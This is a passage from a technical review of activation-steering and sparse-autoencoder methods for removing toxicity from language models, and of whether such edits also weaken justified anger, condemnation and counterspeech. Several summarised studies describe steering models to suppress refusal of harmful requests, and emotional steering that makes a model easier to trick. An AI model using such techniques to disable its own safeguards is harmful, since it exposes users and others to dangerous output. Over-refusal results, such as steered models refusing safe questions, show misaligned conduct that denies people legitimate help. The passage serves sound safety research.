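Goyal and Daumé checked one related behaviour for each trait they steered. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) checked many more. They steered three open chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, towards five goals, one at a time. One goal was to stop the model refusing harmful requests, which shows how easily an attacker could disable its safeguards. Two concerned false statements, one covering those that contradict a text the user supplied and the other those that the model invents. The last two were to reduce stereotyped answers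 and agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups. Their 18 datasets also covered sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

They summarised the results with two formulas:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − unsteered score) ÷ (1 − unsteered score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Effectiveness is averaged over the datasets for the steered behaviour, and entanglement over all the others. Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. Improvements and losses both increase entanglement, and squaring the changes gives large ones extra weight. An entanglement of 10% could mean that 16 measures each moved by 10 points, or that one moved by 40 points and the other 15 didn't move.

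Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and normative judgement (morality and politics) changed most, with entanglement above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models. In the worst cases, scores for social behaviour fell by 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on simple moral questions by 26%. Steering against false statements moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another.

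Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the simplest explanation, a hypothesis they didn't test. The results fit overlap between related traits better than accidental overlap. Reasoning hardly suffered, while refusing a request, judging an act and disagreeing with a user all involve some kind of objection. Test format might account for part of the difference, since the tests of social behaviour grade written replies and the main reasoning tests need only the letter of an answer, but the moral questions are multiple choice too.

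One of the most consistent side effects of suppressing refusal was that the models became more sycophantic. A model that gives in to its users more readily is less likely to contradict a hateful user. This result is only indirect evidence about detoxification, because the experiments suppressed refusal rather than toxicity.

The side effects occurred even though the researchers discarded any steering setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and false statements became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Even with the filter, an edit that barely affects ordinary instructions can still change how a model handles moral questions.

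The result closest to toxicity comes from ToxiGen, a dataset that tests whether a model agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups. Steering against prejudice never achieved an effectiveness above 20%, probably because the models already did well on these tests. Its side effects looked small by comparison, with one method's effectiveness seven to eight times its entanglement in Gemma and Qwen. But this ratio makes the method look better than it is, because effectiveness is a share of the remaining gap and entanglement is an absolute change. For a model that already scores 0.9, an effectiveness of 20% raises the score only to 0.92.

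Suppressing refusal instead greatly increased agreement with toxic statements in Llama but hardly changed it in Qwen, so a side effect in one model may be absent from another. ToxiGen is also a weak test of justified speech, because a model can reject a hateful statement in one word and still be unable to write a forceful reply to it.

Assistant training may make the side effects of steering worse. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and this did not show in aggregate scores. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If the finding holds for toxicity, the many toxicity experiments that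 use models without assistant training would understate the side effects in a chat assistant.

### Steering toxicity in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered toxicity itself, along with sentiment, topic and reading level. They had 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. For each property, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of texts that differ mainly in that property, which gives a cleaner contrast than two unrelated sets of comments.

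Steering with one vector had little effect on the other measured properties, with one exception. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, adding the toxicity vector also made the summaries more negative in sentiment. Steering sentiment had no significant effect on toxicity. Braun and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that negative text isn't necessarily toxic. Safety training could also contribute, by creating a resistance to toxic output that a sentiment vector might be too weak to overcome. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even the toxicity vector produced no toxicity in the summaries until its strength reached about 2, by which point the quality of the text was deteriorating.

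If the effect on sentiment also works in reverse, steering away from toxicity would make text more positive. That would be a problem for condemnation, which has to be negative about something. Braun and colleagues subtracted the toxicity vector, but the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity to remove.

At steering strengths above 2, the summaries also began to include invented facts that suited the steered property, more so for sentiment than for reading level. A model steered hard enough towards pleasant text might therefore misreport a crime as well as describe it more mildly. Larger models stayed coherent and accurate at strengths that damaged the output of smaller ones.

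### Personality vectors at right angles

Partial orthogonalisation protected one behaviour in Goyal and Daumé's standard tests. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They steered two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, up and down along a vector for each trait. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' interview answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They measured the effect on a trait as its score after steering up minus its score after steering down.

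The researchers repeated the test with vectors adjusted so that every pair was perpendicular. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the most affected other trait in brackets:

| Steered trait | Intended effect, original vectors | Largest side effect, original vectors | Intended effect, perpendicular vectors | Largest side effect, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
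| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original vectors, the largest side effect averaged 3.1, as big as the intended effect. Making the vectors perpendicular reduced it only to 2.9. In Ministral-8B it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that perpendicular vectors steered much more weakly, but here the intended effects stayed about the same size and the text got worse. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down.

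Later layers presumably recombine the traits. The experiment may also exaggerate the side effects in two ways. First, the judge is a language model that might itself associate the traits, for example by rating any cheerful, curious answer as low in neuroticism. Second, the steering was very strong. It produced differences of around 3 on a scale that allows at most 4, so answers were close to the extremes on several traits at once. Gentler steering might separate the traits better.

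For toxicity, the result means that a low cosine similarity between a toxicity vector and a condemnation vector isn't enough to show that suppressing toxicity leaves condemnation intact. Researchers would have to measure the model's condemnations directly.

### Justified and unjustified refusals

Like harsh speech, refusal is sometimes justified and sometimes not, and a selective edit would change one kind and leave the other alone. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether choosing a more specific direction makes such an edit possible. They computed 11 refusal directions, each from at least 32 prompts that call for a particular kind of refusal and an equal number of harmless prompts. The kinds include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete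 to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

The researchers then added each direction while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. As the steering got stronger, the model refused more prompts in both groups. At the strength they selected for Gemma-2-9B, it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts, depending on the direction, and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. It made the right decision about half the time, no more often than without steering.

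Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B showed the same trade-off. In both models, the direction derived from incomplete questions was the weakest. Steered with it, Qwen refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, so the weaker direction had no benefit either. Directions built from sparse autoencoder features also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

The test was deliberately hard. The model already refused half of the harmless prompts by mistake, so those prompts probably resembled harmful ones. The researchers also chose steering strengths at which the model refused nearly all harmful prompts, which made it unlikely to answer the harmless ones. But refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths.

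The directions did change the wording of the responses. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about not being human, and the direction for incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion. Directions from one set of unsafe requests led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers. If toxicity works the same way, separate vectors for insults, threats and identity attacks might all weaken condemnation by a similar amount and differ mainly in the style of the condemnation that remains.

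### Steering towards anger

Choi and Weber ran the opposite test and made a model angrier. They trained classifiers to tell angry from joyful text by the activations in Llama-3-70B, then used the directions that separate the two to steer the model towards one emotion or the other. They asked the steered model to "Write one sentence" and collected 40 sentences for each emotion. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were expletives, while the joyful sentences contained none. Three people who didn't know how the sentences were produced rated the emotional tone of the angry ones at 1.1 out of 10 and of the joyful ones at 7.3.

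Raters gave the angry sentences 2.4 out of 10 for coherence. Only about half of the words were recognisable, and expletives made up roughly a fifth of all words. The link between anger and swearing is consistent with results for the "angry" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but text this incoherent is weak evidence of how a model expresses anger in normal use.

The joyful sentences may be more relevant to detoxification, because they were produced by steering away from anger as well as towards joy. Raters gave them 8.5 for coherence, so an edit that removes anger can leave fluent text that would pass a quality check. In this experiment nothing of value was lost, because the prompt gave the model no reason to be angry.

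In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) ran a range of safety tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using only steering methods whose output scored at least 4 out of 5 for fluency. Steering towards anger made the model's language more toxic, and steering towards conscientiousness made it less toxic.

The model also agreed with stereotypes more often when steered with an agreeableness vector. When steered toward joy, it refused fewer dangerous requests and was easier to trick into answering them. As in the sycophancy tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, making a model more pleasant seems to make it less likely to object.

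Steering towards anger made the model somewhat better at protecting private information, perhaps because it gave shorter answers and refused more often. But steering towards either joy or anger made the model less likely to correct false claims in a question, and emotional steering also worsened its explicit moral judgements. A model therefore doesn't need to be angrier than usual to object well, and extra anger may make it worse at this.

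Emotional steering can change a model's decisions as well as its tone. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers, to choose between a certain sum of money and a gamble. When steered with a fear vector, the model gambled less but still took the possible winnings into account. When the researchers put fear into the prompt instead, it almost never gambled. With reasoning switched off, emotional steering mostly affected tone rather than decisions on many of the tasks. An edit that reduces anger might therefore change what a reasoning model concludes about a wrong, but change only the wording in other models. This is a guess based on choices about money, which differ from moral judgements.

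### Why adding anger is a different test from removing toxicity

These experiments show that making a model angrier can make it more toxic, but not that making it less toxic also removes justified anger. To test that, researchers would have to subtract a toxicity vector and then score condemnation, counterspeech or quotation, which none of these experiments did.

The same overlap between anger and toxicity can have an obvious effect on the text when one is added and none when the other is subtracted. In the simplest picture, if adding anger raises the toxicity reading, subtracting toxicity must lower the anger reading, because the dot product of two directions is the same in either order. But the text also depends on how later layers respond to the readings. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the directions for abuse and anger have a dot product of 0.6. Adding 2 units of anger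 to a neutral activation raises its abuse reading by 1.2. Subtracting 0.5 units of abuse from the justified angry sentence lowers its anger reading from 1 to 0.7. If later layers respond to any anger reading above 0.3, that sentence still comes out angry.

Toxicity scoring adds to the uncertainty. Some classifiers flag harmless swearing, so a rise in the score may reflect profanity rather than abuse. Contempt and slurs also make text toxic, so an edit could lower the average score by reducing them while leaving anger mostly intact.

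A direction can produce a behaviour without being necessary for it, as experiments on refusal show. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for refusing hate speech, Gemma-2-9B refused every harmful prompt in the test. Ablating the same direction removed only 0.4% of the model's usual refusals of harmful prompts. They also report, however, that ablating a more general safety direction suppressed most refusals of unsafe requests. Anger could likewise be enough to make text toxic but play little part in most of the toxic text that detoxification prevents.

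Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed 81% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, while ablating the direction for any one kind removed at most 14%. This is apparently because the mixture captured what the kinds have in common. Toxicity vectors usually come from a similarly broad mixture of insults, threats and hateful comments. Hostility may well be part of what these have in common, and justified condemnation needs it too. A vector built from a narrower kind of abuse might therefore suppress less justified speech, but it would probably also suppress less of the other kinds of abuse.

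## Experiments with sparse autoencoders: whether finer features allow selective removal

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features from ordinary text without labels, so researchers don't need examples of each kind of abuse. These features give narrower directions than a difference in means. If abuse and anger are separate features, a developer could switch off the abuse feature and leave the anger feature alone. The developer must also pick the right feature, and removing it must not disturb the rest.

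### How an autoencoder splits an activation

The encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned in training. The function σ is a ReLU or something similar, so every strength is zero or positive. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and ĥ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its strength. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, while its public autoencoders have dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 features. A common training rule minimises

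‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which is lower when the autoencoder uses few features at a time.

The earlier two-trait example shows what this penalty could achieve. Abuse lay along t = (1, 0), anger along g = (0.6, 0.8) and grief along (0, 1). Suppose an autoencoder has exactly these three features. It can rebuild the justified angry sentence, (0.6, 0.8), from 1 unit of anger, with a penalty of 1, or from 0.6 units of abuse and 0.8 of grief, with a penalty of 1.4. Training therefore favours using anger alone. Setting the abuse feature to zero then leaves the angry sentence unchanged, even though the abuse and anger directions overlap, and reduces a purely abusive sentence to (0, 0). No linear edit could do this and also leave grief unchanged, but the autoencoder can, because σ makes its encoder non-linear.

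This advantage depends on using the encoder. If researchers take only the abuse direction from the decoder and subtract 1 unit of it from every activation, the angry sentence's anger reading falls by 0.6, as it would with the same direction from any other source.

### Ablation and three tiers of steering

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of edit on toxicity in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers of each model. To find the features, they ran a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory words through the autoencoder and listed the ten features active on the most tokens. They read automatically generated descriptions of these and discarded the irrelevant features, leaving three to eight per layer.

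They ablated the chosen features by setting them to zero. To steer, they subtracted a feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength and by the feature's highest activation in its training data.

They tried strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 and three rules for where to subtract:

- Constant steering applies the shift at every token.
- Per-input steering applies it to a whole text if any token in the text activates a toxic feature above a threshold.
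- Per-token steering applies it only at the tokens that do so.

The threshold was a tenth of the feature's highest activation. The models generated 20 tokens for each of 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Goyal and colleagues scored these continuations with Detoxify, the open-source package that includes toxic-bert. They also tested five other methods, including DPO, which trains a model to prefer the less toxic of two continuations.

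Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, less than DPO did in either model. Constant steering lowered it much more, to near zero in GPT-2 at layer 5 with strengths of 2 and above, and to about 0.11 in Gemma at a strength of 2.5. Both conditional rules worked almost as well as constant steering in Gemma. In GPT-2, per-token steering left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering.

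The edit that should be most selective removed the least toxicity, probably because the chosen features capture only part of what makes a text toxic. Constant steering removed more toxicity but does not use the encoder's ability to distinguish traits.

GPT-2's near-zero score is also misleading because GPT-4o-mini, which rated the fluency of 250 continuations, found nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent under constant steering at strengths of 1.5 and above. Conditional steering kept more of the text at least partly fluent, so intervening less often did reduce a side effect here. Gemma's results are more informative because its fluency stayed about the same under almost every setting.

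Scores on seven standard benchmarks fell by at most about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma, even under constant steering at full strength. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the edits affect specific concepts without harming general knowledge. But GPT-2 kept most of its benchmark accuracy at a setting where it could hardly write a coherent sentence. Tests that don't detect that failure wouldn't detect the loss of a forceful condemnation either.

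Even per-token steering can shift a token too much, because the shift is the same size however active the feature is. A token just above the threshold gets the same shift as the worst slur. At a strength of 2.5, the shift for that token is almost 25 times as large as the activation that triggered it. Raising the threshold to as high as 0.9 did not significantly change the results. As with later conditional methods, the effect on justified speech depends on what triggers the detector.

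### What the profanity features remove

Goyal and colleagues chose their features with a list of offensive words, so the features probably represent vocabulary more than hostility. A politely worded threat might not activate them at all, while the earlier example of someone swearing over a mother's death probably would. The toxicity score can't show whether the edit removed offensive vocabulary or hostility, because toxic-bert tends to count profanity as toxic whatever its intent. Scores from Perspective agreed closely with Detoxify's in one ablation test (r = 0.91), but both classifiers were trained on comments labelled for Jigsaw.

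How the researchers selected features also affected the results. When they chose by how strongly each feature responded to the same words, the best one at layer 10 of Gemma lowered toxicity only to 0.32 at full strength, compared with 0.11 when they chose by how many words each feature responded to. They describe their definition of toxicity as narrow and recommend human review to avoid removing too much non-violent profanity. They also warn that people could use sparse autoencoders indiscriminately to suppress legitimate discourse.

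Goyal and colleagues tested one kind of justified speech directly. They applied per-token steering at strengths of 1 and 2 to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, then asked it about the history of a swearword and why racial slurs are harmful. Reading the answers by hand, they found that the steered model still explained the words much as before and still described slurs as rooted in oppression and discrimination. However, some offensive words came out censored or altered, which they call "the ideal outcome".

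Many developers of chat assistants would agree, but the change makes the model quote less accurately. One steered answer begins by discussing the history of "the word 'f'". A dictionary entry, a court transcript or a moderator's report often needs the exact word. It is hard to judge how often the model altered words, because the researchers also censored the examples they printed. They tried only a few questions, and none asked the model to condemn someone or answer a hateful post. The test therefore suggests that a model can keep its knowledge of slurs after this edit, but it does not show whether the model can still produce counterspeech.

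### Feature splitting

In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often divides into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may become one for capital L and another for lower-case l. A feature that covers both abuse and anger would have to split in a similar way before a developer could remove only one of them.

Goyal and colleagues found that feature splitting made detoxification less effective. They steered Gemma-2-2B with the best single feature from a dictionary of 16,000 features, then with the best one from a dictionary of 65,000. Average toxicity was 0.062 higher with the larger dictionary. When they steered with the sum of all the larger dictionary's toxic features, the gap shrank to 0.01 and the text remained fluent.

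Goyal and colleagues treat splitting as a fault to correct, which makes sense if the only goal is to reduce toxicity. Narrower features could help preserve justified speech, but adding them together loses that advantage because the sum is another broad direction, like the one Eshraghi and colleagues built from ten features. A developer could instead include the features for slurs and leave out those for ordinary swearing, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test this.

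Some of the recovery may also come from a larger shift, because the sum applies every feature at the average full strength instead of dividing that strength among them. If the directions are perpendicular and equally long, the total shift is about 1.7 times as long with three features as with one, and about 2.8 times as long with eight. A comparison at equal length would show how much of the gain comes from reuniting the split features.

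Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, turned the idea of combining similar features into a general method. Earlier methods rank features by how much they differ between two sets of texts and keep the highest-ranked. Extending the list beyond a few hundred features soon stopped helping, and some partly random selections did better than the top 100. The new method keeps fewer top-ranked features and adds those with the most similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones.

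On Llama-2-7B, the detoxification success rate was 62.8% without steering and 67.9% with an ordinary contrast vector. Steering with autoencoder features ranked by difference in means raised it to 80.8%, and adding similar features raised it to 85.3%. Gains were smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where they ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 percentage points depending on the ranking method, and on Gemma-3-12B, where they were below one point. A measure of fluency hardly changed.

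The features themselves are more revealing than the success rates. Liu and colleagues print the five that ranked highest for detoxifying Gemma-2-2B by difference in means, with two similar features for each:

| Top-ranked feature | Similar features added |
|---|---|
| Creativity and personal expression in art and design | Emoticons and emotion; surprise or disbelief |
| Differing perspectives and values in relationships | Women's health at work; programming errors |
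| Medical test results | Punctuation marking pauses or tone; notable people |
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions; strong negative reactions to people, behaviour or ideas |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Frustration or dissatisfaction; profanity and strong negative emotions |

The dictionary has separate features for anger and vulgar sexual language, as selective removal requires. But the ranking selected both, so it has the same weakness as a difference-in-means vector. Adding similar features then brought in frustration and strong negative reactions to people or behaviour, a description that would fit most condemnation. The method may therefore detoxify better partly because it removes more anger.

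The descriptions are automatic and may be inaccurate, and Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the steered text lost justified anger. Still, a developer could read this list and delete the anger feature before steering, which isn't possible with a single difference-in-means vector. The anger feature and the first profanity feature beside it have a cosine of 0.20, about ten times the typical value for random directions, but ablating one would lower the reading of the other by only 4%, which is somewhat encouraging. The larger problem may be that the profanity feature's description already includes "strong negative emotions".

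### Side effects of steering single features

An early study of a large commercial model found that features with narrow labels can have broad effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen from millions for their connection with social bias or politics. The researchers added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model's accuracy on MMLU and a set of medical questions stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

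Changing a feature's strength had side effects even between −5 and 5. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength across this range increased a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't especially active in texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

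Some wide-ranging effects were useful. A feature for multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and tended to lower bias in all nine categories tested, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. But a developer who wants a model to condemn racism forcefully might not want more neutrality. The researchers estimated each answer from only ten samples, so small differences are unreliable. In preliminary tests, changing the prompt had comparable side effects, so such side effects aren't unique to autoencoders.

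O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found larger losses when they strengthened refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked at the features active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals. They then held that feature at a fixed high value:

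| Measure | Unsteered | Feature fixed at 10 | Feature fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusals of safe prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school maths problems | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The lower setting made refusals of safe prompts nearly seven times as common. On a second set of safe prompts, which includes "How can I kill a Python process?", refusals rose from 22% to 36% at the lower setting and 46% at the higher one. If an edit against toxicity also strengthened refusal, the model could similarly refuse more safe questions about slurs or hate crimes. A written instruction to consider safety raised refusals of unsafe prompts only to 69.5% and refusals of safe prompts to 18.1%, but it hardly affected the exam scores.

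O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers, so over-refusal didn't cause the lower scores. To test whether refusal lowered the scores in some other way, they repeated the experiment with a feature that makes the model talk about philosophy, and the scores fell by similar or larger amounts. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents.

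Research on toxicity needs the same kind of control. If suppressing an unrelated feature equally strongly weakened condemnations just as much, the loss wouldn't be evidence that toxicity and condemnation share a representation.

O'Brien and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80%, refusals of safe ones rose from 3% to 12%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. Benchmarks barely changed in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, so using an autoencoder does not always damage general ability. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the studies used different models, layers and features, and O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a behaviour while Goyal and colleagues suppressed one.

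### Why activating texts don't determine a feature's effects

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which show what the encoder responds to. The effect of steering, however, depends on the decoder's direction and on how later layers process the changed activation. Anthropic's researchers point out that this effect need not match what the encoder responds to, and offer this as a reason for the unexpected effects in Claude 3 Sonnet.

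A feature labeled "racism" might be active for both a racist remark and an objection to it. The label would be accurate in both cases, but a developer couldn't tell from it whether subtracting the feature would reduce racist remarks, objections to them, or both.

Context adds a further complication. For a small shift, the change in a later feature's activation u is approximately

Δu ≈ α (∇u · d)

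Here d is the added direction, and ∇u gives the later feature's sensitivity to each number in the activation. This sensitivity can vary between sentences, so adding the same d can have different effects.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how much a feature's effects vary between passages. Duan sampled 300 features in each of four models, added each feature's direction to the last token of many Wikipedia passages, and compared the change in next-word scores on each passage with the feature's average change. In tests on fresh passages, the absolute cosine between the two averaged more than 0.8 in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and between 0.5 and slightly above 0.6 in GPT-2 Small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the two larger models, then, a feature's effect on one passage was a poor predictor of its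 effect on another. Some of the passages were ones in which the feature wasn't normally active, so its effects may be more consistent where it is.

Duan also tried to predict side effects before steering, using measures that included how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often the features are active together, and how widely the direction affects next-word scores. Features were ranked by how many later features each was predicted to disturb, and the correlation with the actual ranking ranged from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama.

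This allowed some useful screening of features. In Llama, features predicted to steer cleanly disturbed 26% fewer later features, per unit of effect, than those predicted not to. In Gemma the reduction was only 4%, and the best single predictor differed between the models. The measure also treats all later features alike, so losing anger counts no more than changing punctuation. Researchers concerned with justified speech could use the same method but count disturbances to anger, condemnation and dialect separately.

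In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with more easily understood features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, varying the design and the number of features active at a time. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 for the intended concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and took the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

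The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was stronger when few features were active at once (0.54 in the sparsest group) and disappeared when many were.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word. Average steering scores more than doubled in all three models (from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, for example). The percentage gain was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (−0.069), though this comparison somewhat disadvantages interpretable autoencoders because large percentage gains are easier from a low starting score. But selecting features by how much they change the output doesn't make their effects more specific, and neither score measures what happens to related traits.

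Labels can be unreliable even for choosing a feature. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's demonstrations with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced basic steering but found it sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context, and they had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. Abuse, contempt and moral outrage have similar themes, so a developer trying to remove only abuse would face the same difficulty.

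### Training a dictionary to keep traits apart

The choice of penalty can affect how well an autoencoder separates traits. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the feature strengths, so it tends to be lower when a description is spread over several features. In the three-feature example, the exact description of the angry sentence with the lowest L2 penalty is 0.3 units of abuse, 0.5 of anger and 0.4 of grief. Switching off abuse then lowers the sentence's anger reading from 1 to 0.82. With an L1 penalty, the description contains no abuse, so switching off abuse leaves the anger reading unchanged.

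Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, measured this difference in three open models. They trained autoencoders that differed only in their penalty, and used them to steer the models towards short, safe or long routes through a grid. At each step they recorded how far the features moved in relation to the other two kinds of route. L2 caused more of this collateral drift in every model and for every kind of route, up to 4.9 times as much.

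The benefit to the output was smaller. Steering Qwen3-4B towards safe routes succeeded 14.8% of the time when the method was applied directly to the activations and 15.2% with an autoencoder, which also lowered the share of invalid routes from 23.5% to 20.1%. Less drift among the features therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement in the text. Separating routes may also be easier than separating abuse from anger, because no route can be both the shortest and the longest, while many texts are both abusive and angry.

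Labels can separate concepts more directly. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train an autoencoder in the usual way, then reserve one feature, or slot, for each concept on a list. They train it further on labelled examples so that each concept activates its own slot. This training also penalises correlations between the reserved slots and the other features, and requires the slots to contain enough information to predict the answer.

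AlignSAE was tested on a version of GPT-2 that answers questions about 1,000 invented people. The six concepts were facts such as birth city, employer and university. An ordinary autoencoder spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of features, while AlignSAE concentrated it in about one. When the questions were reworded, the correct slot was still the most active about 91% of the time.

The slots also controlled the model's answers. When Yang and colleagues added the direction for a different concept, the model gave the corresponding fact 85% of the time. For example, it answered a question about a person's date of birth with their university. Without the penalty on correlations, the success rate was 5%, so keeping a concept out of the other features was essential. Success fell to 23% when the added direction was five times as strong.

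Researchers could try reserving slots for abuse, anger, swearing and condemnation, then switching off only the abuse slot. Labels for these traits would be much harder to obtain than labels for where an invented person was born, because raters disagree about what counts as abuse. Researchers would also need many examples of anger without abuse, which toxicity datasets often lack. The training rule would have to change too, because it allows only one correct concept per example. On an angry insult, it would train the autoencoder to suppress either the abuse slot or the anger slot. A separate yes-or-no label for each trait would avoid this.

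Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one slots are a product of their training and may not reflect how the language model stores the concepts. Even with separate slots for abuse and anger, the model's later layers might use the two together, so removing one could weaken the other.

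## Experiments with conditional steering: intervening only on some inputs

A developer who can't find a direction that captures toxicity without also capturing anger can still use the mixed direction, but apply it less often. Conditional steering adds a detector, or gate, whose output sets how strongly the edit applies to each input or token. Goyal and colleagues' per-input and per-token rules are simple gates built on autoencoder features. Newer gates work with many kinds of steering vector, and some methods also adapt the steering direction to the text.

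### A gate for every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a gate that turns steering up or down at each token. The researchers work at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, and they call the method DSAS. If T(h) is the steered version of an activation h, DSAS replaces h with a blend of the two:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

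The gate value g(h) lies between 0 and 1. When steering subtracts a fixed vector, the formula simplifies to h′ = h − g(h)αv, so a gate value of 0.9 applies 90% of the shift.

The gate itself is a logistic regression, a standard classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

g(h) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

To fit θ and b, the researchers take 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. They average the activations over each sentence, because nobody has labelled which words make it toxic. They then reduce the averages to their five main axes of variation and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. Each layer they steer gets its own gate. Although each gate is fitted to sentence averages, it applies to one token's activation at a time while the model writes.

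They added the gate to three steering methods and tested it on prompts from a dataset called Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. For each method, they report the strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. These are the results for difference-in-means steering:

| Model | Steering | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
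|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 25.5 | 13.65 | 60.8 |
| | Without gate | 13.7 | 14.27 | 60.0 |
| | With DSAS | 8.6 | 14.16 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 18.5 | 14.81 | 53.1 |
| | Without gate | 4.5 | 15.52 | 51.8 |
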